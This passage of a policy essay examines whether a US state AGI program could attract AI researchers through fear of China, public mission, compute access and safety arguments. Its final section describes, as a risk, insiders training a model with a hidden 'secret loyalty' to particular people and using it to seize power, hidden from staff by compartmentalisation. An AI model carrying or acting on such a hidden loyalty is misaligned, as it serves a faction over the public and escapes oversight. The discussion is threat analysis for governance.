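Katzke and Futerman also question whether the United States could win the race and keep its lead. They argue that China would keep pace if it could steal the program's results, and would have more reason to attack if it could not. Strict security is the obvious defence against theft, but they point out that it may put off the best researchers.

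Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner about treaties can be made precise with a simple game. Each country chooses whether to race or hold back. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country believes its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth

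2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better for a country when 10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9, where p is the probability that its rival also holds back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because both countries would prefer restraint if they could trust each other.

The result depends on the value of winning alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would also hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman give victory a low value because they expect it to bring war, loss of control or tyranny. They also think inspectors could verify an agreement, since a superintelligence project would need large and visible facilities. Aschenbrenner would probably reject both the low value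 and the hope that rivals could trust each other.

They concede that a country concerned only with its own survival might still race. If it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build one, racing would look like the smaller risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could nevertheless lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

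This reply is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly and be decisive. A researcher who expects AGI to spread gradually through the economy has less reason to fear the race or to join a secret program to win it. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a country might gain more from using AGI widely than from building it first.

### How close is China?

Most current estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. In April 2026, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight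 months behind. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, says that the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement, because a test on which every strong model scores near the top will show almost no gap. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 91 and 93 percent on graduate-level science questions, but 42 and 80 percent on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

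These estimates are uncomfortable for anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's reasoning. He gives the example of pausing for six months to make superintelligence safe, which would use up at least two thirds of a six-to-nine-month lead.

But fear of China alone is not a reason to prefer the government to a frontier lab. In 1942 a physicist who wanted to beat Germany to the bomb had to work for an Allied government, because no company was building one. An AI researcher who wants to beat China can stay at Anthropic or OpenAI, work on models that are already ahead, and keep a frontier lab's salary. The government would have to show that its program could do something the labs could not, such as stop theft or pool their compute. Fear of China should therefore be a stronger draw to a merger or contract, where researchers keep much of their current work, than to a new laboratory that might slow the labs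 down by taking their staff.

### Do AI researchers share the fear?

There is little evidence about what researchers themselves think. In a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, AI professionals were not visibly more willing to work on a project when it was described as a response to an adversary. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that people in San Francisco who expected AGI too often ignored national security, and that many of his young friends took freedom and democracy for granted. If he was right, fear of a rival was not yet common among the people a state program would most need.

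Some industry leaders do make the argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". But executives have commercial reasons to emphasise competition with China, and their staff may not agree with them. Other prominent researchers want both countries to stop. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be made safely.

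Chinese progress has alarmed the industry. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) describes Silicon Valley's reaction to a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. It is difficult to tell from such reactions how many researchers fear Chinese military dominance and how many fear a cheaper competitor. Of these two fears, only the first gives researchers much reason to take a government job.

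### When the estimate is wrong or the threat fades

American experts also overestimated the Soviet Union, as they had Germany. In the late 1950s, US intelligence expected it to have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles within a few years, far more than the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, went to work on the problem at RAND, a research institute funded mainly by the Air Force. He recalls in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that he told his former Harvard adviser he would gladly work there without pay. He also declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it.

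Ellsberg is a rare example of someone who put a monetary value on fear of a rival as a motive, though RAND never tested it because his starting salary matched the most his father had ever earned. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four intercontinental ballistic missiles and the United States about forty. Ellsberg was shocked, but he still worked for RAND and the Pentagon for most of the following decade.

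Estimates of China's position in AI have also varied widely, though more of the evidence is public. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3's successor ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index in October. In November, the Hoover Institution estimated that the United States led by six to nine months and had about seven times as much compute. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and other pressures.

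Researchers can check public models themselves, but inside a state program they would have to rely on intelligence estimates of what China is building in secret. The people running the program would have an interest in making the threat seem alarming. Researchers might also not hear promptly if China stopped, just as many people at Los Alamos probably did not hear that Germany had stopped work on a bomb.

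Past programs kept most of their staff even after the original threat had faded, because people had become interested in the work, found another enemy or worried about their careers. The same reasons would probably keep some researchers in a state AGI program. The program would have more trouble keeping people if the United States and China agreed to a halt that each could verify. Researchers who had joined to beat China would then have the same reason to leave that Rotblat had, and many could move to far better-paid jobs.

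## How far do patriotism and public mission attract technical staff?

A researcher who fears no rival might still join a state AGI program because she loves her country, wants to serve the public, or cares about a particular task that she thinks a government does best. These motives would lead her to different choices if the job moved, though recruiters tend to treat them as one. Suppose the government closes its AI laboratory and an allied country opens an identical one. Patriotism gives her no reason to follow the work abroad. If she wants to serve the public, she might take another government post at home, even outside AI. If she cares about the task, she will go wherever people are doing it, including to a company.

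### Measuring the wish to serve

In 1990, James Perry and Lois Wise, two American scholars of public administration, proposed the idea of public service motivation, a person's disposition to respond to motives found mainly or only in public institutions. They counted patriotism and attachment to a particular program among those motives. They predicted that people with more of this disposition would be more likely to seek public jobs, and that public employers who attracted them could rely less on pay. A state AGI program would need both predictions to hold.

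Perry published the standard questionnaire on public service motivation in 1996. People rate how far they agree with 24 statements about interest in policymaking, commitment to the public interest, compassion and self-sacrifice. One statement, for example, is that they would make large sacrifices for the good of society. Hardly any of the statements are about love of country, and a nurse at a private hospital could score as high as one at a public hospital.

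Public employees often score higher than private ones on public-spiritedness, but most studies surveyed people only once, after they had taken their jobs. Public-spirited people may have sought out public work, but the work may also have made them more public-spirited, or colleagues who cared less about service may have left. Recruiters can appeal to public spirit only if people have it before they apply. Evidence from Germany is discouraging for recruiters. Public and private employees there have almost identical scores, and students' scores are linked more closely to the occupation they choose than to the sector. If AI researchers are similar, a public-spirited student might choose to work on AI safety and be just as happy to do it at a company.

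### An experiment on police recruitment

Experiments can show more directly whether an appeal to service brings in applicants. Linos (2018), in *More Than Public Service*, compared several appeals during a police recruitment drive in Chattanooga, Tennessee. According to the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019), the sample was 21,991 registered voters aged 21 to 39, each the youngest voter in their household. Some received one of four postcards at random, and the rest received none.

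| Postcard | Share who applied |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21% |
| Service | 0.32% |
| Impact | 0.44% |
| Career benefits | 0.56% |
| Challenge of the job | 0.60% |

The career and challenge postcards nearly tripled applications, and Linos saw no sign that the extra applicants were worse. The service postcard's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. If the five groups were the same size, about 14 people applied after receiving the service postcard and 26 after the challenge postcard. With so few applicants, the challenge postcard's advantage over the service postcard is less certain than the percentages suggest.

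The most likely reason for the weak result is that police forces have advertised their work as public service for decades. People who wanted to serve had probably already thought about joining, so the postcard told them nothing new. According to the Behavioral Insights Team, serving officers still rank helping the community as their main reason for doing the job. A desire to serve can therefore be the main reason people hold a job even when appeals to service bring in few new applicants. The People Lab's *Evidence-based strategies for hiring a strong and diverse workforce* (2022) warns that governments that keep appealing to service will keep attracting similar candidates.

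Trials in other cities gave mixed results. In Tacoma, Washington, the service postcard worked on people who had not been in the armed forces but not on veterans, which fits the idea that the appeal only persuades people who haven't heard it before. When the Behavioral Insights Team combined results from Chattanooga, Tacoma and South Bend, Indiana, the challenge postcard again did best, but only the service postcard significantly raised the share of applicants who were Black. In Fort Worth, Texas, the team emailed people who had already expressed interest in joining the police. The application rates were 3.4 percent with no email, 3.6 percent after a service email and 4.0 percent after a career email, differences so small that they could easily be chance.

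The ranking of the messages probably carries over poorly to AI researchers. Applying to the police takes an evening, and the experiment did not track who took the job or stayed. A state AGI program would approach a small number of people individually and ask many of them to give up most of their pay. The explanation for the result may carry over better. Frontier labs have told their staff for years that the work is difficult and important, so a challenge from another employer would be nothing new. Few of those staff have had a serious approach from a government. An appeal to public service might therefore do better with them than it did with police recruits, though this is an untested guess.

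### The UK AI Security Institute

The closest modern case is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It has hired several senior people from the companies whose models it tests.

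Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she had led the governance team, to become chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2023. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, joined in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. Pawan Mudigonda, a research director in 2026, also came from DeepMind, according to AISI's *About* page. Others came from universities and intelligence agencies, so AISI's total headcount overstates its success in hiring from frontier labs.

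The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement, which closed in September 2026, puts most salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure, about $195,000, is almost exactly the ceiling of the US General Schedule. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work at the institute.

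A recruit who gave up $2 million a year for AISI's top salary would have taken a pay cut of about 90 percent. Anyone who accepted that cut either already had a lot of money or valued the work far more than Stern's biologists valued publishing. But the report gives no names for these packages, and companies often quote them as totals over several years. A $2 million package spread over four years is $500,000 a year, which makes the cut about 61 percent.

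Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, made the largest known sacrifice. After joining AISI, he sold his Anthropic stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. A stake worth $100,000 at the start of that period would have grown to as much as $22.5 million, before allowing for new shares issued. Hogarth told the New York Times that the choice was expensive but right. His case shows that conflict-of-interest rules can cost a recruit who holds shares in a frontier lab far more than the cut in salary.

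### What the recruits said

Leung took a big pay cut because she wanted to influence how governments and companies control AI, according to Perrigo's TIME profile *Jade Leung*. She argued that a body representing the public should make the important decisions, and that companies building the models could not do this themselves.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for joining. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and he thought he could achieve more at AISI than on a company's safety team because few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice before moving, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He also found it a relief to do work he was confident was good, because safety research at a lab can speed up AI as well as make it safer.

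Leung and Irving both cared mainly about a task, though Irving also wanted to do it inside a government. Neither mentioned love of Britain. These are public statements by senior staff, and Irving's essay ends by inviting readers to apply, so neither was likely to dwell on doubts or less noble motives. The statements also leave out everyone who turned AISI down.

### How long they stayed

Several staff described their time at AISI to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which implies that they expected to leave. Irving stayed for about two years. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favourite job so far, but says he is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and will start a nonprofit research organisation there. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator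 leaves civil service* (2024) reports. Leung, who has stayed longer, became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, almost three years after joining, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The top post has changed hands more often. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ in 2026, and Henry de Zoete took over that August (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

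There are too few of these careers to give a retention rate to compare with Anthropic's, but they suggest that some people will accept a large pay cut for two or three years. Working for two years at a tenth of one's usual pay costs much less than doing so for a whole career, especially for someone who can return to a frontier lab afterwards. The "reduced freedom to leave" in Aschenbrenner's proposed program would make that cost much harder to predict.

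AISI grew from more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 by November 2026, a net gain of roughly 28 a year. At that rate, a program would need more than ten years to assemble 300 people. AISI could probably have grown faster with a larger budget than its current £66 million a year, so its growth doesn't measure how many people were willing to join. Its record still shows that a government can assemble a respected technical team at civil service pay, although AISI's team is smaller than Aschenbrenner's core group of a few hundred.

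### Explanations other than mission

AISI made a government job unusually easy to accept by paying most of its technical staff outside the usual civil service scale for digital specialists and adding an allowance to their basic salary. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the basic salary of £74,605. It is unclear how many people would have joined for the basic salary alone.

The institute also hires faster than most of government. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that leading AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it let AISI fill some posts without the usual open competition, and later raised the number of such posts. In the United States, even the faster routes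 for hiring outside experts usually take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Speed and the allowance help explain how AISI turned interest into appointments, but they cannot explain why anyone with a multimillion-dollar offer was interested.

Access to unreleased models is a stronger alternative explanation for why some recruits join. AISI tests models from several companies before release, which appeals to university researchers who could not otherwise see them. This access appeals much less to people leaving frontier labs, who often give up deeper access to their employer's models. Irving notes that some research is still easiest inside a company because it needs full access to a model's internal workings or very large-scale training.

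AISI's access to models is also insecure, because it has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026 the White House asked American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days.

Ordinary working conditions may matter as well. AISI lets staff publish and work partly from home. Its office is in central London, so researchers at DeepMind, which has its headquarters in the city, can join without moving. The basic requirements are a criminal record check and a standard identity and employment check, although some posts need more. The secret, remote program that Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI describe would offer few of these conditions. AISI is therefore good evidence that mission can compensate for low pay when a government job has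 few other deterrents, but weak evidence that it would compensate for low pay, isolation and surveillance together.

### The limits of patriotism

The AI Security Institute (AISI) could not have relied on patriotism, because it recruits from all over the world. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, is an American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

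An American program would have a similar reason to appeal to something other than patriotism, since well over half of frontier-lab researchers were born abroad, according to the estimate given to Gladstone AI. Some of them are US citizens who may feel deeply loyal to the country that took them in, as several refugee physicists on the Manhattan Project did. Others may feel more loyal to another country or to none, and many noncitizens could not get a security clearance however loyal they felt. An appeal based on preventing an AI catastrophe reaches more people because it doesn't depend on where they come from. But that appeal would be harder to make if the program were presented as an American victory over China.

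### Competing with other missions

Researchers who want a mission may also choose a company over the state. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. A researcher on one of those teams can pursue much the same goal as at AISI, with far higher pay and closer access to the most capable models. People also move from government to companies. Matt Clifford, the architect of Britain's AI strategy, took a role at Anthropic in 2026 and resigned in September as chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

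AISI's main advantage over the labs was independence. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes AISI as a place to work on safety without industry's conflicts of interest. Irving also valued its direct influence on policy. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of safety commitments that governments were negotiating with AI companies for a summit in Seoul. Yet he wrote in 2026 that AISI sometimes did good work because it was part of the government, and sometimes simply because it was an independent organisation full of talented people. His next job was at a charity, which also offered independence.

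A state AGI program would lose much of this advantage, because it would be building AGI itself under pressure to finish before a rival. People who joined AISI to check the work of AI companies might see the program as another developer that needs checking. The program could still offer a mission that no company can match, which is to build AGI for the public instead of shareholders, under the control of an elected government. That would appeal most to researchers who already think the state should build AGI and who trust the government in power to use it well.

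## Would privileged access to compute attract AI researchers?

Of the five draws, compute is the only one a government could buy. AI researchers test most ideas by training a model and measuring how well it performs, so compute limits how many ideas one person can try. If a typical experiment uses 50 chips for a week, a researcher with 50 chips can run 52 a year, while one with 500 can run about 520. Compute also limits the size of each experiment, which matters because a method that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one. A researcher with 500 chips can repeat a promising test at ten times the size in a week, which would take at least ten weeks with 50 chips.

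An employer's total compute limits the size of the models it can train, but a researcher's own share matters more day to day. That share depends on how many researchers split the compute and how much the employer needs to serve customers. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. A state program without customers could give all its compute to research, at least until the armed forces wanted to use the models.

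Access to unreleased models and classified data is a benefit separate from compute. Frontier-lab staff would gain nothing from the program's models unless these were at least as good as their employer's, and a government might bar foreign staff from some of them. Classified data, such as nuclear test records, would be new to lab staff, but would probably appeal to people interested in weapons physics or intelligence work and much less to those whose goal is AGI.

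### What researchers said in 2022

The most detailed survey suggests that compute matters less to most AI researchers than its cost might imply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full. The survey team listed about 31,000 people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or held technical AI jobs in industry. In 2022, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Two thirds of those who finished worked at universities, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government.

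The survey asked respondents about the project they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. In the previous two years, 76 percent had revised projects at least sometimes because they lacked compute, but 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason.

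Heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about having enough in future, and heavy users at universities worried most. Heavy users were also more likely to call compute an important factor in leaving academia. They are the respondents most like frontier-lab staff, but there were few of them. The survey's top category was projects that used more than 500,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU, the main type of AI chip, running for one hour). OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do 500,000 GPU-hours of work in about 17 minutes.

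The survey is a poor guide to frontier researchers today. It took place months before the release of ChatGPT and had a response rate under 2 percent. It also asked what projects needed, not what would make someone change jobs. A researcher who thinks talent matters most may want talented colleagues, and a new government laboratory would have few at first.

Newer evidence from universities suggests more frustration with computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in 2024, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with it at three out of five or lower. The sample is small and includes nobody at a frontier lab.

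Asked which government resources would be useful, 325 respondents to the CSET survey chose grants and 268 chose compute. A few doubted that government compute would stay up to date, and one argued that officials are bad at predicting what researchers will need.

### What researchers have done

Many AI researchers have moved from universities to companies, which usually have far more compute. In *Science* in 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies also pay much better, so these moves cannot show how much compute mattered. Most academics in the CSET survey did not name compute as a major reason they might leave.

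Meta made compute part of its recruiting pitch in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised that the new superintelligence team would have by far the most compute per researcher in the industry. He said recruits used to ask how large their teams would be, but now wanted as few people reporting to them and as many GPUs as possible. Meta could promise this without having the most compute overall. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks Meta's lab fourth of five by total compute at the end of 2025, with a little over half as much as OpenAI.

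Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to say that his recruits were not coming just for the money, and the pay offers were so large that nobody can separate the effect of compute from the effect of pay. Compute also did not make people stay. Two recruits returned to OpenAI within about a month, and Meta's ratio of hires to departures in 2025 was far lower than Anthropic's.

The dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team is better evidence that researchers care about compute for its own sake. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, which made its research harder and harder. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the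 team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and never came close to providing the promised 20 percent.

Leike had other complaints, above all that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor with its own compute. His case shows that a shortage of compute can help drive out a senior researcher who is well paid and believes in the mission.

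As worded, OpenAI's promise was also less generous than it sounded. OpenAI had compute equal to about 103,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 20,600, which would have been 1.2 percent of what OpenAI had two years later. OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. A researcher offered compute by a government would still do well to ask for a share of the program's future compute instead of its current stock, and for a way to check that the share arrives. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates its compute.

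### What the government has in late 2026

Governments use compute to recruit. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing equipment. The US government has more, but most of it is for other kinds of science. The Energy Department uses El Capitan, ranked the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025, mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The machine has about 44,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI.

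Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reports that the first supercomputer for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's effort to speed up science with AI, began operating in November 2026. Los Alamos will get two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). University researchers can use Horizon, a publicly funded machine in Texas that Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, calls the country's most powerful academic supercomputer.

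The largest plan is for a centre with 100,000 GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that in July the laboratory was still asking companies how they could help build it. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. By comparison, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was on track to have 1.44 million GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

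Private spending is also far higher. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports federal commitments of more than $5 billion, plus $40 million in cloud and AI credits from Microsoft over three years. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026 alone, which works out to $40 million about every nine hours.

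### Compute per researcher

A small program could still offer each researcher a lot of compute, because fewer people would share it. The comparison below uses OpenAI, the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute that year for research and training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* suggests about fourfold growth in 2026.

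The other numbers are assumptions. OpenAI has 2,000 researchers who share its research compute equally, and the state program has 300, in line with Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred. The program has a whole machine to itself. Argonne's GPUs are Nvidia GB200s, each worth 2.53 H100s by the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Employer | Compute for research, in H100s | Researchers | H100s per researcher |
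|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 2,000 | 440 |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 | 3,500,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| State program with El Capitan | 44,000 | 300 | 150 |
| State program with Argonne's planned centre | 253,000 | 300 | 840 |

A researcher using El Capitan would have less than a tenth as much compute as a researcher at OpenAI. At the planned Argonne centre, they would have about half as much, but the centre does not exist yet and OpenAI's compute will have grown again before it opens. If OpenAI has 4,000 researchers instead of 2,000, its per-researcher figure for the end of 2026 falls to about 870, almost the same as at Argonne. Labs don't divide compute equally, and the senior researchers a government would most want probably control far more than the average.

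To match OpenAI's average of 1,700 H100 equivalents per researcher, the program would need about 520,000 for its 300 researchers, or 207,000 GB200s. These would draw about 430 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest operating AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. The program would therefore need less than half the power capacity of one existing private site.

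### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that training a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders had thought. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. He attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

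The government may already own enough compute for one such run. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second at its peak. If El Capitan's 44,000 processors ran at 30 percent of that speed, which is optimistic for a machine designed to simulate physics, 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ / (44,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 3.8 million seconds

or about 44 days. But a run of that size produces a frontier model only for people who know the best current algorithms. Those people work at the labs, so the program would need to recruit some of them before its chips were worth much.

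Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account implies that a researcher's own share of compute matters more relative to the size of the largest machine. It also implies that researchers who know the algorithms have more bargaining power, because a government could buy chips much more easily than it could replace those researchers.

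### How a state could offer more

Compute would attract frontier researchers only if the state owned more of it than the labs, requisitioned some of theirs, or gave each researcher a larger share than a lab would. Owning more looks unrealistic for a new laboratory. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a centre that took 18 months to build would need about six times the capacity of today's largest site to equal the record when it opened.

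Giving each person a larger share of compute is more achievable. If Argonne's estimate scales up, the 207,000 GPUs in the example would cost at least $12 billion, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in four months. The advantage would shrink as the program hired more people, and the program would have to keep buying chips to stay level with the labs. At OpenAI's recent growth rate, a share that matched the company's average at the end of 2026 would be a quarter of the new average a year later.

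Requisitioning data centres would be faster. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so the government could take over the data centres without taking over the labs. This would make the program more attractive by increasing its compute and reducing what researchers could use if they stayed where they were. But it would also slow down the companies that are keeping the United States ahead of China, and some researchers might resent an employer that had taken their chips.

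A merger would combine the labs' staff and compute without increasing the total compute. The program could give researchers more of it by cutting off the labs' customers. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025, so at a lab like that, researchers would have roughly twice as much. But customers' payments help buy the chips, so the government would then have to pay for them itself.

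## Should safety-minded researchers join?

Safety-minded researchers are those whose choice of job depends heavily on reducing the chance of catastrophic harm from AI. Even if a state program offered plenty of compute, they would want to know whether their joining would make a catastrophe less likely. This is separate from whether the government should start a program. A researcher might think the program is a mistake but join once it exists because cautious staff would make it safer, or approve of it but decide that she could do more good elsewhere.

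*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It considers whether the program should exist by comparing one project with several on racing, theft and the concentration of power. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but it is very unsure. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on that question and covers how to make such a project safer if it happens. Both works are about a program that doesn't exist, so their conclusions depend on guesses about how officials in Washington and Beijing would behave.

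### The case for joining

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner forecasts a government project, partly because he thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence. If he is right, cautious researchers who refuse to join will leave the project to less cautious people rather than stop it.

The program might also face less commercial pressure. Frontier labs lose customers and investors when they fall behind, so each has a reason to shorten its safety testing when a rival is about to release a model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. If the government ran the only American project, it could set one level of danger at which training must stop, and there would be no domestic competitor to gain by ignoring it.

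Forethought replies that competition can also make companies safer, because rivals examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within about a year. A single program would have no domestic rival whose practices it could copy or whose criticism could embarrass it. Regulation could restrain several labs without merging them.

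Security matters to safety-minded researchers because a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards. One program would have fewer systems to guard than several labs, and it could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more tempting target, so China might attack it sooner and harder. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to help more against weaker thieves than against China. The government could also help several labs defend themselves.

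Pooling the labs' compute in a state program might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time to pause when systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, and bureaucracy might slow the American program. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the program as a race against China would find it politically hard to pause. Cautious staff might persuade it to, and this is the part of the argument for joining that depends on who joins.

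### The case against joining

Forethought worries most about concentration of power. Competing labs can expose each other's misconduct, because each employs people who would understand it and has a reason to publicise it. If one program employed most of those people, they would work for the organisation they might need to expose. A small group inside could train a model with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve particular people, and few outsiders would have the skill and access to find it. In the worst case, the group could use the model to seize power permanently.

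Congress could require the program to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or bar it from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such limits would last. Competition pushes companies to sell their models, but a state program would do so only while the policy lasted. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project shared between governments, which might spread power more widely, though Forethought describes most of that work as unfinished.

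A safety-minded researcher might see a reason to join in the danger of secret loyalties, which are harder to install if the people training the model refuse to help. But she could protect the public this way only if she knew about the attempt. Under compartmentalisation, which limits each person's knowledge to what their task requires, she might never learn what a colleague had added to the training data.

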